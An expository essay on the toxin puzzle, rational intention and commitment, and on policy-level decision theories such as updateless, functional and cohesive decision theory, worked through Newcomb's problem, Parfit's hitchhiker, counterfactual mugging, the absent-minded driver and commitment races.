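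Gauthier's argument, as Kroon reports it, appeals to the unity of an agent over time. Suppose a leader forms the intention to carry out a threat, and has good reasons for forming it. If she then faces a situation she had already considered, and she has not changed, it seems odd to call her rational for forming the intention but irrational for acting on it. Kroon replies that this appeal to unity also counts against the threat. The leader refuses to do pointless and terrible things in every other part of her life, so she already has to go against her own character to form the intention.

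This theory survives one version of the bootstrapping objection. The researcher who agreed to a worthless workshop can't use the theory to justify her mistake, because her decision was itself a bad one. But Levy describes another version that still applies. The million dollars makes it rational to intend to drink. Drinking won't bring any of that money, so the reason for the intention isn't a reason to drink.

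Some people answer that the drinker has promised herself to drink. Levy doubts that she has a moral duty to keep such a promise, since she made it only to get rich. At most, she can say that keeping it serves her long-term interest, but so does avoiding the pain, and by the afternoon all she has left to decide is whether to suffer that pain.

Gauthier later gave up his first theory because of what it implied about threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argues that an agent may reasonably judge that making a threat is her best option, but if the threat fails, she knows that making it hasn't helped her. If she carries it out anyway, she ignores this knowledge and makes things worse for herself.

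### Gauthier's second answer

Gauthier's later theory begins with a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers can each do better by harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and the other's a week later. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he needn't worry about his reputation, and he doesn't care what happens to his neighbour. Once the neighbour has helped him, returning the help would take effort and bring him no benefit. The neighbour can work this out and won't help, so both harvest alone. Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller who must convince a driver that he will pay once he reaches town, is in the same position as the first farmer.

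If the first farmer could sincerely assure his neighbour that he would return the help, he would do better, even after returning it. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has been reasoning badly. People normally judge each act by its own results, but Gauthier proposes judging a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the options it opens up. A farmer whose way of deliberating lets him keep his word can give assurances that other people believe, which he couldn't do if he always chose whatever would benefit him most from then on.

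Gauthier still doesn't think people should keep every commitment. *Assure and Threaten* gives two examples. In one, a man promises to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He should break the promise, since the meeting matters little to either of them. In the other, a buyer offers $100 for an object that the seller would have sold for $50. He should pay even though a lower offer would have been better, because the object is worth $100 to him and he would have done worse by making no offer. An agent should therefore compare keeping her commitment with having made none, rather than with having made the best one available.

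The test takes three steps:

1. Work out how well things will go if the agent does the best thing she can do that is compatible with her commitment.
2. Work out how well things would have gone if she had made no commitment and had then done whatever was best.
3. If the first figure is higher, she should keep the commitment. If it isn't, she should do whatever is best from now on.

In Gauthier's example of a threat, two farmers share a lane. The one who lives further along it wants to stop helping to maintain it, because he knows that his neighbour needs the lane and will maintain it alone if necessary. The neighbour threatens to let the whole lane fall into disrepair if the first farmer stops helping. If the first farmer stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the neighbour without a usable lane. The neighbour would have been better off making no threat and maintaining the lane alone.

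In the following table, the figures for the harvest are Gauthier's, and those for the lane are illustrative.

| Situation at the time of acting | Carry out the commitment | Depart from it now | Never have made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin: the money has arrived | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Harvest: the neighbour has helped | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Lane: the neighbour has stopped anyway | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Nuclear threat: the enemy has attacked | −150 | −100 | −100 at worst |

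Kavka compares the first two columns, so on his view the agent should break the commitment in every row. Gauthier's later test compares the first column with the third. It therefore supports drinking the toxin and returning the neighbour's help, but not abandoning the lane or retaliating. On his 1984 theory, the agent should carry out the commitment in all four rows, provided it offered the best prospects when she made it.

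The obvious objection is that the third column no longer matters by the afternoon, because the woman with the vial can't go back and refuse the offer. She can drink and get 90 or not drink and get 100, and Gauthier recommends drinking. He answers the objection by imagining a binding device. The billionaire lets her spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube that will release the toxin into her mouth in the morning. For a million dollars, the night would be worth it. Gauthier thinks that making up her mind to drink must then be even better, because she would get the money without the bad night. He says it is mad not to be the sort of person who would drink.

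This is a strong argument for being such a person. But on the couch she has nothing left to decide, whereas someone who has only made up her mind still has to choose to drink. The couch example therefore shows that she would do well to make sure she will drink, but not that she has a reason to drink if she finds herself free to refuse.

### What happens when commitments carry risk

Gauthier's later test works less well when an assurance may turn out badly. He gives a version of the harvest in which helping each other has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. Before he knows which it will be, an exchange of help is worth

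0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

to him, while harvesting alone is worth 5. So he wants to promise his help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with zero, when he would have had 5 if he had never made it. By the later test he should then break it.

His neighbour can foresee this. If the promise holds only when the first farmer is lucky, the neighbour expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping but gets 9 if he doesn't help, so he stays at home. Only an unconditional promise, worth 10 to him, would persuade him. The first farmer loses a good bargain because he can't commit himself to keeping his promise if he is unlucky. MacIntosh points out that an assurance of this kind has the same structure as a threat, so there are far fewer useful commitments under the 1994 theory than under the one it replaced.

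Gauthier tries to justify some costly acts of retaliation by appealing to general policies. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating this time may cost more than it gains, even counting the benefit to the firm's reputation. But if the policy's past gains exceed this loss, the firm is still better off than if it had never adopted the policy, and Gauthier concludes that it should retaliate. For example, if the policy has already brought the firm 15 and retaliating now costs 5, the firm is still 10 ahead.

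The verdict then depends on how broadly the agent describes her commitment, because carrying out the failed threat is worthwhile as part of a policy but not on its own. The firm will also keep the 15 whether or not it retaliates, unless it would lose some future benefit by breaking the policy. The argument will therefore convince only people who already think that gains they have secured from a commitment can be a reason to keep it.

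Appealing to a policy doesn't justify threats of nuclear war. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring disaster on the person who made it. No earlier benefits could make up for that disaster, so a rational agent wouldn't carry out such a threat, and if she knows this, she can't sincerely make it. Gauthier accepts that she may therefore be unable to protect herself in cases where a sincere threat would have worked. He doesn't think any theory can avoid this problem completely, because an agent's expectations change over time, and no account of her reasons can guarantee that her acts will look best from every point in her life.

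Part of the interest in these theories comes from moral philosophy. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, discusses Gauthier's account of cooperation as a response to people who accept that some moral claims are true but see no reason to act on them. If Gauthier is right, even the selfish farmer has a reason to return his neighbour's help. The farming case matters more for this purpose than the toxin puzzle, and a theory that gets the toxin puzzle wrong might still be right about the farmers.

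### Bratman and regret

Michael Bratman agrees with Kavka that the woman shouldn't drink, but he thinks plans can sometimes give people a reason to resist what they want at the time. In his essay *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, he asks how a person will feel about her choice when the plan is over. Under his *no-regret condition*, she should stick to a plan against her present preference only if she would later be glad she had stuck to it, and would regret it if she hadn't.

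For example, a pianist decides to drink only one glass of wine at dinner before a performance. When someone offers her a second glass, she would rather have it than play well. But she knows she would regret accepting it by the end of the evening, so she has good reason to refuse. The toxin case is different. Someone who planned to drink the toxin will end up with the same amount of money whether or not she drinks it, and drinking it will only have made her ill. She would regret drinking it, so she shouldn't. The same reasoning applies to a leader deciding whether to retaliate after a threat has failed.

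The no-regret condition explains why sticking to a plan seems sensible for people who face temptation and pointless for someone holding the vial. But the farmer in Florida won't regret leaving his neighbour to harvest alone, unless he feels guilty or cares about keeping his word. The condition therefore gives a purely selfish farmer no reason to return the help, and he loses the benefits of cooperation. People who like Gauthier's view because it supports cooperation will think this is reason enough to reject the condition.

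### Becoming irrational, or wanting something else

Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by making them. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally under its influence.

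On this view, it could be rational for the woman to make herself believe that she should drink the toxin, but it would still be irrational for her to drink it. Gauthier discusses this position through an imaginary opponent who, he says, might be Parfit. The opponent points out that a useful belief need not be true. A farmer may do better if he believes that he ought to return his neighbour's help, but this doesn't mean that he ought to. The farmer can't arrange to drop this false belief as soon as he has been helped, because his neighbour might realize what he was planning.

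Gauthier objects that Parfit's account of rationality is self-defeating, because a person who reasons correctly will sometimes do worse than one who reasons incorrectly. He thinks we shouldn't accept such an account when another avoids the problem. Levy doesn't think this rules out Parfit's view, and it is hard to see why it should. A rich man may do better if he can't open his own safe, but that doesn't show that anything is wrong with being able to open safes. Similarly, being rational may sometimes make people worse off, especially when others reward or punish them for how they reason.

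Parfit's position is the simplest account of the conflict between the two evaluations. The plan is wise to choose but the act is unwise, so an agent who wants the benefit has to make sure that she will act unwisely. The position's weakness is that this is hard to do in practice. The billionaire forbids hypnosis and similar methods, and a government that made its leaders irrational could hardly be sure that they would be irrational only about retaliation.

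MacIntosh proposes that the agent change what she wants. He argues that Gauthier's theories can't support assurances any more than threats, because of what he calls the reversion problem, which arises when the agent acts after other people have responded to her disposition. Suppose the farmer becomes disposed to return help because this will benefit him. Once his neighbour has helped, the farmer can benefit again by losing the disposition, so the reasoning that led him to adopt it now favours giving it up.

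If the farmer instead comes to care more about keeping his promises than about his original goals, he has no such reason to change back, because he now wants most to return the help. MacIntosh thinks it is rational for an agent to revise her aims in this way whenever this would serve her existing aims. A leader who hates harm could come to value retaliation for its own sake, and then both threaten it and carry it out.

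MacIntosh expects many philosophers to see such a change of aims as bad faith, and he argues that their objection leads to contradictions. A more basic difficulty is that people can't choose their desires at will any more than their intentions. The woman who doesn't want to drink the toxin can't start wanting to by midnight just because somebody will pay her. Even if people could choose their desires, a new desire would remove the conflict only by changing how they judge the act. Retaliation is still a disaster by the leader's original aim of preventing harm, and someone who cares about that aim should weigh the chance of disaster before acquiring a new one.

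### Is rational choice theory self-defeating?

According to rational choice theory, a rational agent chooses whatever best satisfies her preferences. Gauthier and others have used the toxin puzzle to argue that the theory defeats itself, since people who follow it miss the million. One defence is that the theory doesn't forbid intending to drink. Suppose the billionaire offers a million dollars to someone who intends to give one dollar of it back. She will be better off keeping the dollar, just as the woman with the toxin will be better off not drinking. But it seems absurd that no rational person could sincerely intend to return one dollar in exchange for a million.

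Defenders who use this example judge an intention by what the agent gains over the whole course of action she can plan. Whether it is rational for her to intend to return the dollar, or to drink the toxin, then depends partly on how well she can control her intentions. If she can't form the intention, they see that as a limit on her abilities, not a flaw in the theory. They add that trying may be worthwhile even if she will probably fail. A one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a million dollars is worth about $1,000, before subtracting the small expected cost of carrying out the intention.

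The one-dollar offer is persuasive, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Most people care at least slightly about doing what they said they would do, which could easily matter more to them than a dollar. If so, they most want to return the dollar when the time comes, and there is no conflict to explain. A test of the theory needs someone who cares only about money. It is much less obvious that she could intend to return the dollar, and Kavka could say that she is in the same position as before. The argument about trying doesn't refute him either, because he could accept that an attempt is worth making and still expect it to fail.

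In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) uses a mathematical model to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. He replaces Kavka's perfect scanner with a fallible lie detector, which recognizes a lie with probability *P*<sub>sen</sub> (0.8 in his example) and a true statement with probability *P*<sub>spec</sub> (0.9). The prize is worth *M* (1,000,000), and drinking the toxin costs *T* (100,000). A person can intend to drink or not, and can tell the truth about that intention or lie.

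| | Tells the truth | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Intends to drink** | *P*<sub>spec</sub>*M* − *T* = 800,000 | *P*<sub>sen</sub>*M* − *T* = 700,000 |
| **Doesn't intend to drink** | *M* − *P*<sub>spec</sub>*M* = 100,000 | *M* − *P*<sub>sen</sub>*M* = 200,000 |

The best option is to intend to drink and to say so. If the detector is equally good at recognizing lies and true statements, it only has to be right more than 55% of the time for this to be better at these values. But Wapner thinks that a rational person can't intend to drink, because she knows she will have no reason to drink when the day comes. She can only deny her real intention and hope that the detector makes a mistake, which is worth 200,000.

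The model subtracts the harm from the toxin from the result for everyone who intends to drink. This assumes that people who form the intention will carry it out, which is what the two sides dispute. The figures show how much a person would gain if she could commit herself to drinking, which fits Gauthier's view that the plan as a whole is worth having. They can't show whether she should drink once she has the money.

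Wapner compares the puzzle to a golf swing. A golfer's follow-through can't affect where the ball goes, but a golfer who knows an injury will stop her from following through can't swing properly. He also notes that, because the puzzle doesn't require a perfect detector, researchers could test whether real people believe they must drink in order to have the intention. As far as he knows, nobody has yet.

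## How do decision theories rank whole policies and single acts?

Decision theorists usually study cases like the toxin puzzle through Newcomb's problem, which has a predictor in place of the brain scanner. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor has already guessed her choice, and he put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone.

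Whatever the predictor has done, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one. But if he predicts well, people who take one box usually leave much richer than people who take both. Decision theories differ on what she should do because some rank an act by its effects, some rank it by what it is evidence for, and some rank whole policies instead.

### Effects, evidence and policies

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a general formula for the expected utility of an act *a*:

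EU(*a*) = the sum, over every possibility *w*, of cr(*w* : *a*) × *u*(*w*)

Here *u*(*w*) is how much the agent values possibility *w*, and cr(*w* : *a*) is the probability she assigns to *w* when she considers doing *a*. The standard theories differ in how they calculate this probability.

*Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of *w* given that she does *a*. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time. Taking one box is then good evidence that the million is there:

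One box: 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000

Both boxes: 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000

*Causal decision theory* uses the probability that *w* would come about if she did *a*. Her choice can't move money that is already in place, so the chance that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts. If that chance is *q*, taking only the opaque box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so she should take both.

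Policy-level theories, which come in several versions, evaluate a rule for acting from a standpoint the agent occupied, or might have occupied, before she was in the situation. She then does whatever the best rule prescribes.

Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, an agent chooses a policy as though she were still at the planning stage. She still considers possibilities that her observations have since ruled out, though her actions under the policy can depend on what she observes.

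Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks which output of that function would have the best results. If the predictor has worked out the function's output, that output determines both her choice and his prediction, so she takes one box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that the predictor needn't reason as she does, as long as he bases his own decision on an analysis of hers.

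In Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, an agent ranks comprehensive strategies by her initial probabilities and initial values, and follows the best one. A comprehensive strategy is a rule that picks an act for every decision problem she could face. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she could have. This resembles resolute choice, but a resolute chooser sticks to a plan because she made it, while Meacham's agent needn't have made any plan. She also needs no special willpower or foresight.

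### A rescue and a lost coin toss

Evidential decision theory and the policy-level theories both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but they recommend different choices when the agent already knows what was predicted.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him when they arrive, and he can't force her to. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* values the danger of being left there at −$1,000,000. Suppose the fare is $1,000 and the driver, who reads faces well, is right 99% of the time about whether she will pay.

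Policy of paying: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990

Policy of not paying: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Choosing the policy of paying is therefore worth +$979,010, but following it once she is in town is worth −$1,000. A causal decision theorist won't pay, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidential decision theorist won't pay either. In the desert, paying would have been excellent evidence of a rescue, but in town she already knows that she has been rescued. The driver foresees that neither will pay and usually leaves them behind. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory does better than both rivals here, since its followers pay and the driver can tell that they will.

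Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, if only out of gratitude. Paying is harder to accept in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov introduced on LessWrong. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Omega now appears, explains the setup, and says the coin landed tails.

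*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* sets out the calculation that someone could have made before the toss:

0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = +$4,950

A policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the value of choosing to be a payer is +$4,950. The value of following is −$100. Unlike the hitchhiker, who was rescued, this agent gets nothing for her money, and she knows this when she pays. She also could not arrange a binding device, because she first heard of the game after the toss.

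| Theory | What it evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Hitchhiker, in town | Coin toss, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | What an act would bring about | Both boxes | Don't pay | Don't pay |
| **Evidential** | What an act is evidence for | One box | Don't pay | Don't pay |
| **Policy-level** | A whole policy, from an earlier standpoint | One box | Pay | Pay |

The bottom row assumes that the earlier standpoint comes before the agent learns the result of the toss, and that she evaluates policies evidentially or functionally. Meacham also allows a causal version of cohesive decision theory. If Newcomb's predictor made his prediction before she was born, no policy she could adopt would affect it, so on the causal version she takes both boxes.

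### Is it an excuse that the agent can't bind herself?

Causal and evidential decision theorists could avoid being left in the desert if they could bind themselves to pay. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that this kind of loss isn't a fault in the standard theories, because some situations exploit rational agents who can't bind themselves, and being unable to do so isn't a failure of rationality.

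In their own example, which involves no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and being expelled is worth −10. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't make the difference between a finite and an infinite number. So she takes every piece and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden by stopping after the first hundred.

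Causal and evidential decision theory would both let Eve bind herself to stop if she could. Meacham replies that this describes a different decision problem, one with extra options. This defense would be fair if no theory could help her without a binding device, but cohesive decision theory can, since it lets her follow a strategy of stopping. Meacham's reply works well for Eve, because everyone agrees that −9 is a bad result and that she could have avoided it. It is less effective for the coin toss, where people disagree about whether keeping the $100 is a mistake.

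Meacham also discusses a case in which new information makes an evidential decision theorist poorer. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If he says she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if he says she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees, and can expect to gain $7. Before hearing any predictions, the evidential decision theorist would have bound herself to bet on the Yankees. If she chose a policy from that standpoint, she would make the same bets without being bound.

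### The absent-minded driver

In all these cases, the agent learns something or gets a new offer between when she might have chosen a plan and when she has to follow it. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised a case in which the two evaluations seem to conflict even though the agent learns nothing unexpected and his tastes don't change.

An absent-minded driver needs to take the second exit from the motorway to get home, an outcome worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first, so any plan must treat both alike. However, he may decide whether to exit at random, for example by flipping a biased coin.

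Let *p* be the probability that he continues at an exit. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and neither with probability *p*². Before he sets off, the plan is worth

0 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero when *p* = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue two times out of three, which is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always exiting is worth 0.

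He sets off and reaches an exit, as he knew he would. He doesn't know which one it is. If he made this journey three times using his plan, he would on average reach the first exit three times and the second exit twice. So he might reasonably believe that the chance of being at the first is 3/5. If he now chooses *p* afresh, for this exit and any later one, he expects

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × [4(1 − *p*) + *p*] = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*²

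This is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the planned 2/3. A driver who continued only one time in three would average 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per journey, less than the 4/3 from the original plan, even though the calculation seems to support exiting more often than he planned.

The figure of 3/5 is also no longer correct once he changes his mind, because exiting more often means he reaches the second exit less often. If his belief has to match the policy he settles on, this reasoning leads him to continue with probability 4/9. That policy is worth about 1.19 per journey, still less than 4/3.

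Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that he has different things to consider at the two stages but deny that there is any paradox. In their view, the calculation lets him control too much. At an exit he can decide only what to do there. He can't decide what to do at the other one, though he knows that the same reasoning will lead him to the same answer. Suppose, then, that he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is at the first exit and continues, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from what follows. His two options are therefore worth

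Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Since they are equal, he has no reason to depart from his plan. He could not settle on any other probability, because if he expected to continue more often than 2/3 at the other exit, he would do best to leave here, and if he expected to continue less often, to drive on. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that the driver's evaluation of his plan changes but he only appears to be in danger of abandoning it.

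Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, were not persuaded. They ask why the driver should treat changing his mind now as no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also think the conflict is clearest when he cannot randomize. The best plan is then to continue every time, for a value of 1. But a driver who always continues is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. If he instead expects to leave every time, he must be at the first exit, so he should drive on. Neither choice is stable on Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, although always continuing is clearly the best plan in advance.

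Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, adds that indifference gives the driver no reason to use a 2/3 coin rather than any other. The driver knows he ought to be just as indifferent at the other exit, so it is hard to see how he can be sure he would use a 2/3 coin there. Schwarz traces the conflict to the belief of 3/5. It comes from counting every exit the driver expects to reach as a separate case, as in the "thirder" answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability and memory loss. The rival "halfer" rule keeps the coin's original chances and divides them among the exits. If the driver uses this rule consistently, the value of each policy at an exit is again 4*p* − 3*p*², and the conflict disappears.

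Updateless agents don't have to settle this dispute. They repeat the calculation from the start of the journey and continue with probability 2/3, without forming any belief about which exit they have reached. This is simple and gives the driver the best average result. But it treats the probability of being at the first exit as irrelevant to what he should do, which is hard to accept for people who see a decision as a response to one's present situation.

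### Can causal decision theory recover the best policy?

A causal decision theorist may be able to reach the same answers by changing what she believes about where she is. Suppose Newcomb's predictor makes his prediction by running a simulation of her, which can't tell that it is a simulation. When she faces the boxes, she should then think that she may be the simulation, whose choice does cause the predictor to fill the box. If she gives this a probability of one half, taking one box is better by

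0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how far this idea extends to problems in which other people, predictors or copies act in ways that depend on the agent's policy. The dependence can take almost any form. For example, a twin's chance of cooperating might rise with hers. The agent's beliefs about where she is follow a generalized version of the rule that gave the driver his probability of 3/5. She treats whatever depends on her policy as a place where she might be, whether or not she believes anyone is literally simulating her.

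Their main result applies when the other parties' behaviour is a differentiable function of her policy, so that a small change in her policy produces a roughly proportional change in theirs. Under some beliefs, causal decision theory then permits the policy that is best in advance, meaning that an agent who expects to follow that policy can see no better act than those it prescribes.

Causal decision theory may also permit bad policies. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora must cooperate twice for it to count, and the second time she does not remember the first. Theodora's chance of cooperating rises with Dorothea's. Causal decision theory with the modified beliefs permits Dorothea to cooperate about 88% of the time, about 36% of the time, or never. In advance, these policies are worth roughly 2.19, 1.68 and 2.08 to her, so the first is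 the best and the second is the worst. A bad policy can pass because the test checks only whether a small shift in policy would help, and a small shift makes almost no difference near the worst policy, just as near the best. An agent who wants the best policy still has to compare whole policies.

The method can fail if the dependence has jumps. Suppose Newcomb's predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent's chance of taking only that box is at least 51%, and otherwise leaves it empty. The best policy is to take one box exactly 51% of the time, which always gets her the $1,000,000 and gets her the extra $1,000 49% of the time. To be willing to randomize, a causal decision theorist must see the two acts as equally good. This requires her to give a probability of 1/1,001 to being the simulation, or 1/2,001 if the prize is $2,000,000. But her belief about whether she is the simulation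 shouldn't depend on the size of the prize. Cooper and colleagues show that in some discontinuous cases no reasonable rule for forming such beliefs always makes causal decision theory compatible with the best policy. Their results also assume that, once the other parties' policies are fixed, those parties' choices are independent of each other.

### Objections to judging whole policies

The most common objection is that policy-level theories tell people to do things they know will make them worse off. William MacAskill makes it in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with a case in which an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb, which will kill her if she takes it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that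 the agent would take the right-hand box. The predictor has since died, and the agent will never meet another.

If the agent values her life at $10 million, a policy of taking the left-hand box has an expected cost of almost nothing, because the chance of finding a bomb there is one in 10²⁴. A policy of taking the right-hand box almost certainly costs her $100. Under functional decision theory, she should therefore take the left-hand box, even though she can see that it will kill her.

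Schwarz makes similar complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, a man is being blackmailed and would lose less by paying than by having his secret exposed. Functional decision theory still recommends refusing, because blackmailers don't target people they expect to refuse, but this man has already been targeted. In another case, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends having children, even though his choice can't affect whether he was born.

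Defenders reply that these cases describe only the occasions when a good policy works out badly. In the discussion of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, one commenter argues that, by a simple calculation, agents who refuse blackmail and have the children do better on average. The critics can accept this because, like Parfit, they hold that agents can benefit from being the sort who refuse, even though refusing is irrational once the blackmail has begun. Some would get the benefits by changing what agents care about, much as MacIntosh proposed, so that the hitchhiker should pay even under causal decision theory.

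The defenders have a better argument in a variant of the coin toss. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way. Someone who considers only the effects of paying always refuses and gets nothing. The refuser can't object that payers do better only on average, since they do better however the coin lands. She can still reply that, given what she would have done on the other result, paying would only cost her $100. The variant shows that choosing each act by its effects can leave an agent poorer every time, but people who already accept that being rational may lose them money needn't change their minds.

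Another objection is that the earlier standpoint is arbitrary. Before the toss, heads has a probability of one half, but after it the agent knows that the coin landed tails. If *h* is the probability of heads from the chosen standpoint, a policy of paying is worthwhile when

$10,000 × *h* > $100 × (1 − *h*)

which holds if *h* is above about 1%. So the verdict depends on whether she judges the policy from before or after the time when she could have learned the result. This is harder to settle if Omega uses a mathematical fact in place of a coin, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is even. An agent who could do the sum has no obvious moment at which the answer was still open.

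Meacham admits that using the first probabilities a person ever had seems arbitrary, since one could as well use her last ones. He prefers the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, or those of an ideal person in her position. This is more principled, but philosophers disagree about whether such probabilities exist and whether they are the same for everyone. Meacham also answers people who ask why she shouldn't do what is reasonable by her present beliefs. He says the question assumes that standard decision theory is right if "reasonable" means what that theory recommends. What she has learned still affects what she does, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. In his view, the case for the strategy-based theory depends on whether it gives the right answers, so people who think it plainly foolish to pay in the coin toss have a reason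 to reject it.

Functional decision theory also requires an agent to know which other things in the world depend on the function she is computing, a difficulty that cohesive decision theory avoids. An exact copy of her clearly depends on it, but it is unclear whether a driver who reads faces does, or a relative who thinks a little like her. Nobody has given a precise account of when two systems compute the same function.

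### Does rationality extend over time?

Brian Hedden's *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that what a person should rationally do at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. Her earlier plans and choices matter only through what she now believes and wants. Her past and future selves are in much the same position as other people. A series of choices can therefore end badly even though each was rational, just as two prisoners can each act rationally and both end up in jail for longer. On this view, Eve's expulsion from Eden shows only that her successive selves couldn't coordinate.

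This view conflicts with how people ordinarily treat their decisions. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, points out that a person remains in rational control when the time comes to act on an earlier decision. The decision doesn't force her to act, yet it appears to have authority over her. If Hedden is right, either this appearance is misleading or the authority comes from something she still believes or wants, such as her belief that her earlier self had more time to think.

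However, time-slice rationality doesn't rule out policy-level theories. Meacham describes a second version of cohesive decision theory in which the agent uses her present values and her present estimate of what her initial probabilities might have been, so her choice depends only on what is in her mind at the time. Such an agent would pay Omega even though she has never made a plan or a promise. Hedden's view is therefore a much stronger objection to resolute choice, which treats a past decision as a reason, than to a theory in which the agent reconstructs the best policy each time she acts.

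### Commitment races

In the cases so far, a single agent faces nature, its own forgetful self, or a predictor with fixed habits. Judging policies from an earlier standpoint is harder when two agents who both judge this way face each other.

Suppose Anna and Ben have to divide $100. If their demands add up to more than that, they both get nothing. Without commitments, they would split the money equally. But if Anna irrevocably commits to demanding $80 and Ben learns of it, the best he can do is accept $20. Ben can do the same to her, so each wants to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo gave this problem its usual name, a *commitment race*, in a 2019 forum post.

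| | Ben commits to $80 | Ben doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna commits to $80** | Both get $0 | Anna $80, Ben $20 |
| **Anna doesn't commit** | Anna $20, Ben $80 | Both get $50 |

If each must decide before hearing from the other, and Anna assigns probability *q* to Ben committing, then committing is worth 80(1 − *q*) to her and waiting is worth 50(1 − *q*) + 20*q*. Committing is better as long as *q* is below 0.6. If they reason alike and each commits with probability 0.6, each expects $32, less than the $50 each would get if both waited, and 36% of the time both commit and get nothing. If Anna has committed and then finds that Ben has too, the value of following is −$20, because she would get $20 by giving way and nothing by following through.

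The rush to commit first makes this worse. An agent who stops to learn what the other wants, or what a fair division would be, may find that the other has already committed. Agents therefore have an incentive to commit while they still know very little, when they are most likely to make demands that nobody can meet.

Policy-level theories don't remove the problem. An updateless agent doesn't need to hurry to commit, because she can act at any time as though she had committed at the outset. But if Ben is updateless too, he can do the same, and they each have to choose a policy at the planning stage without knowing the other's choice. This moves their conflict to an earlier time, where game theory still offers no general solution to it.

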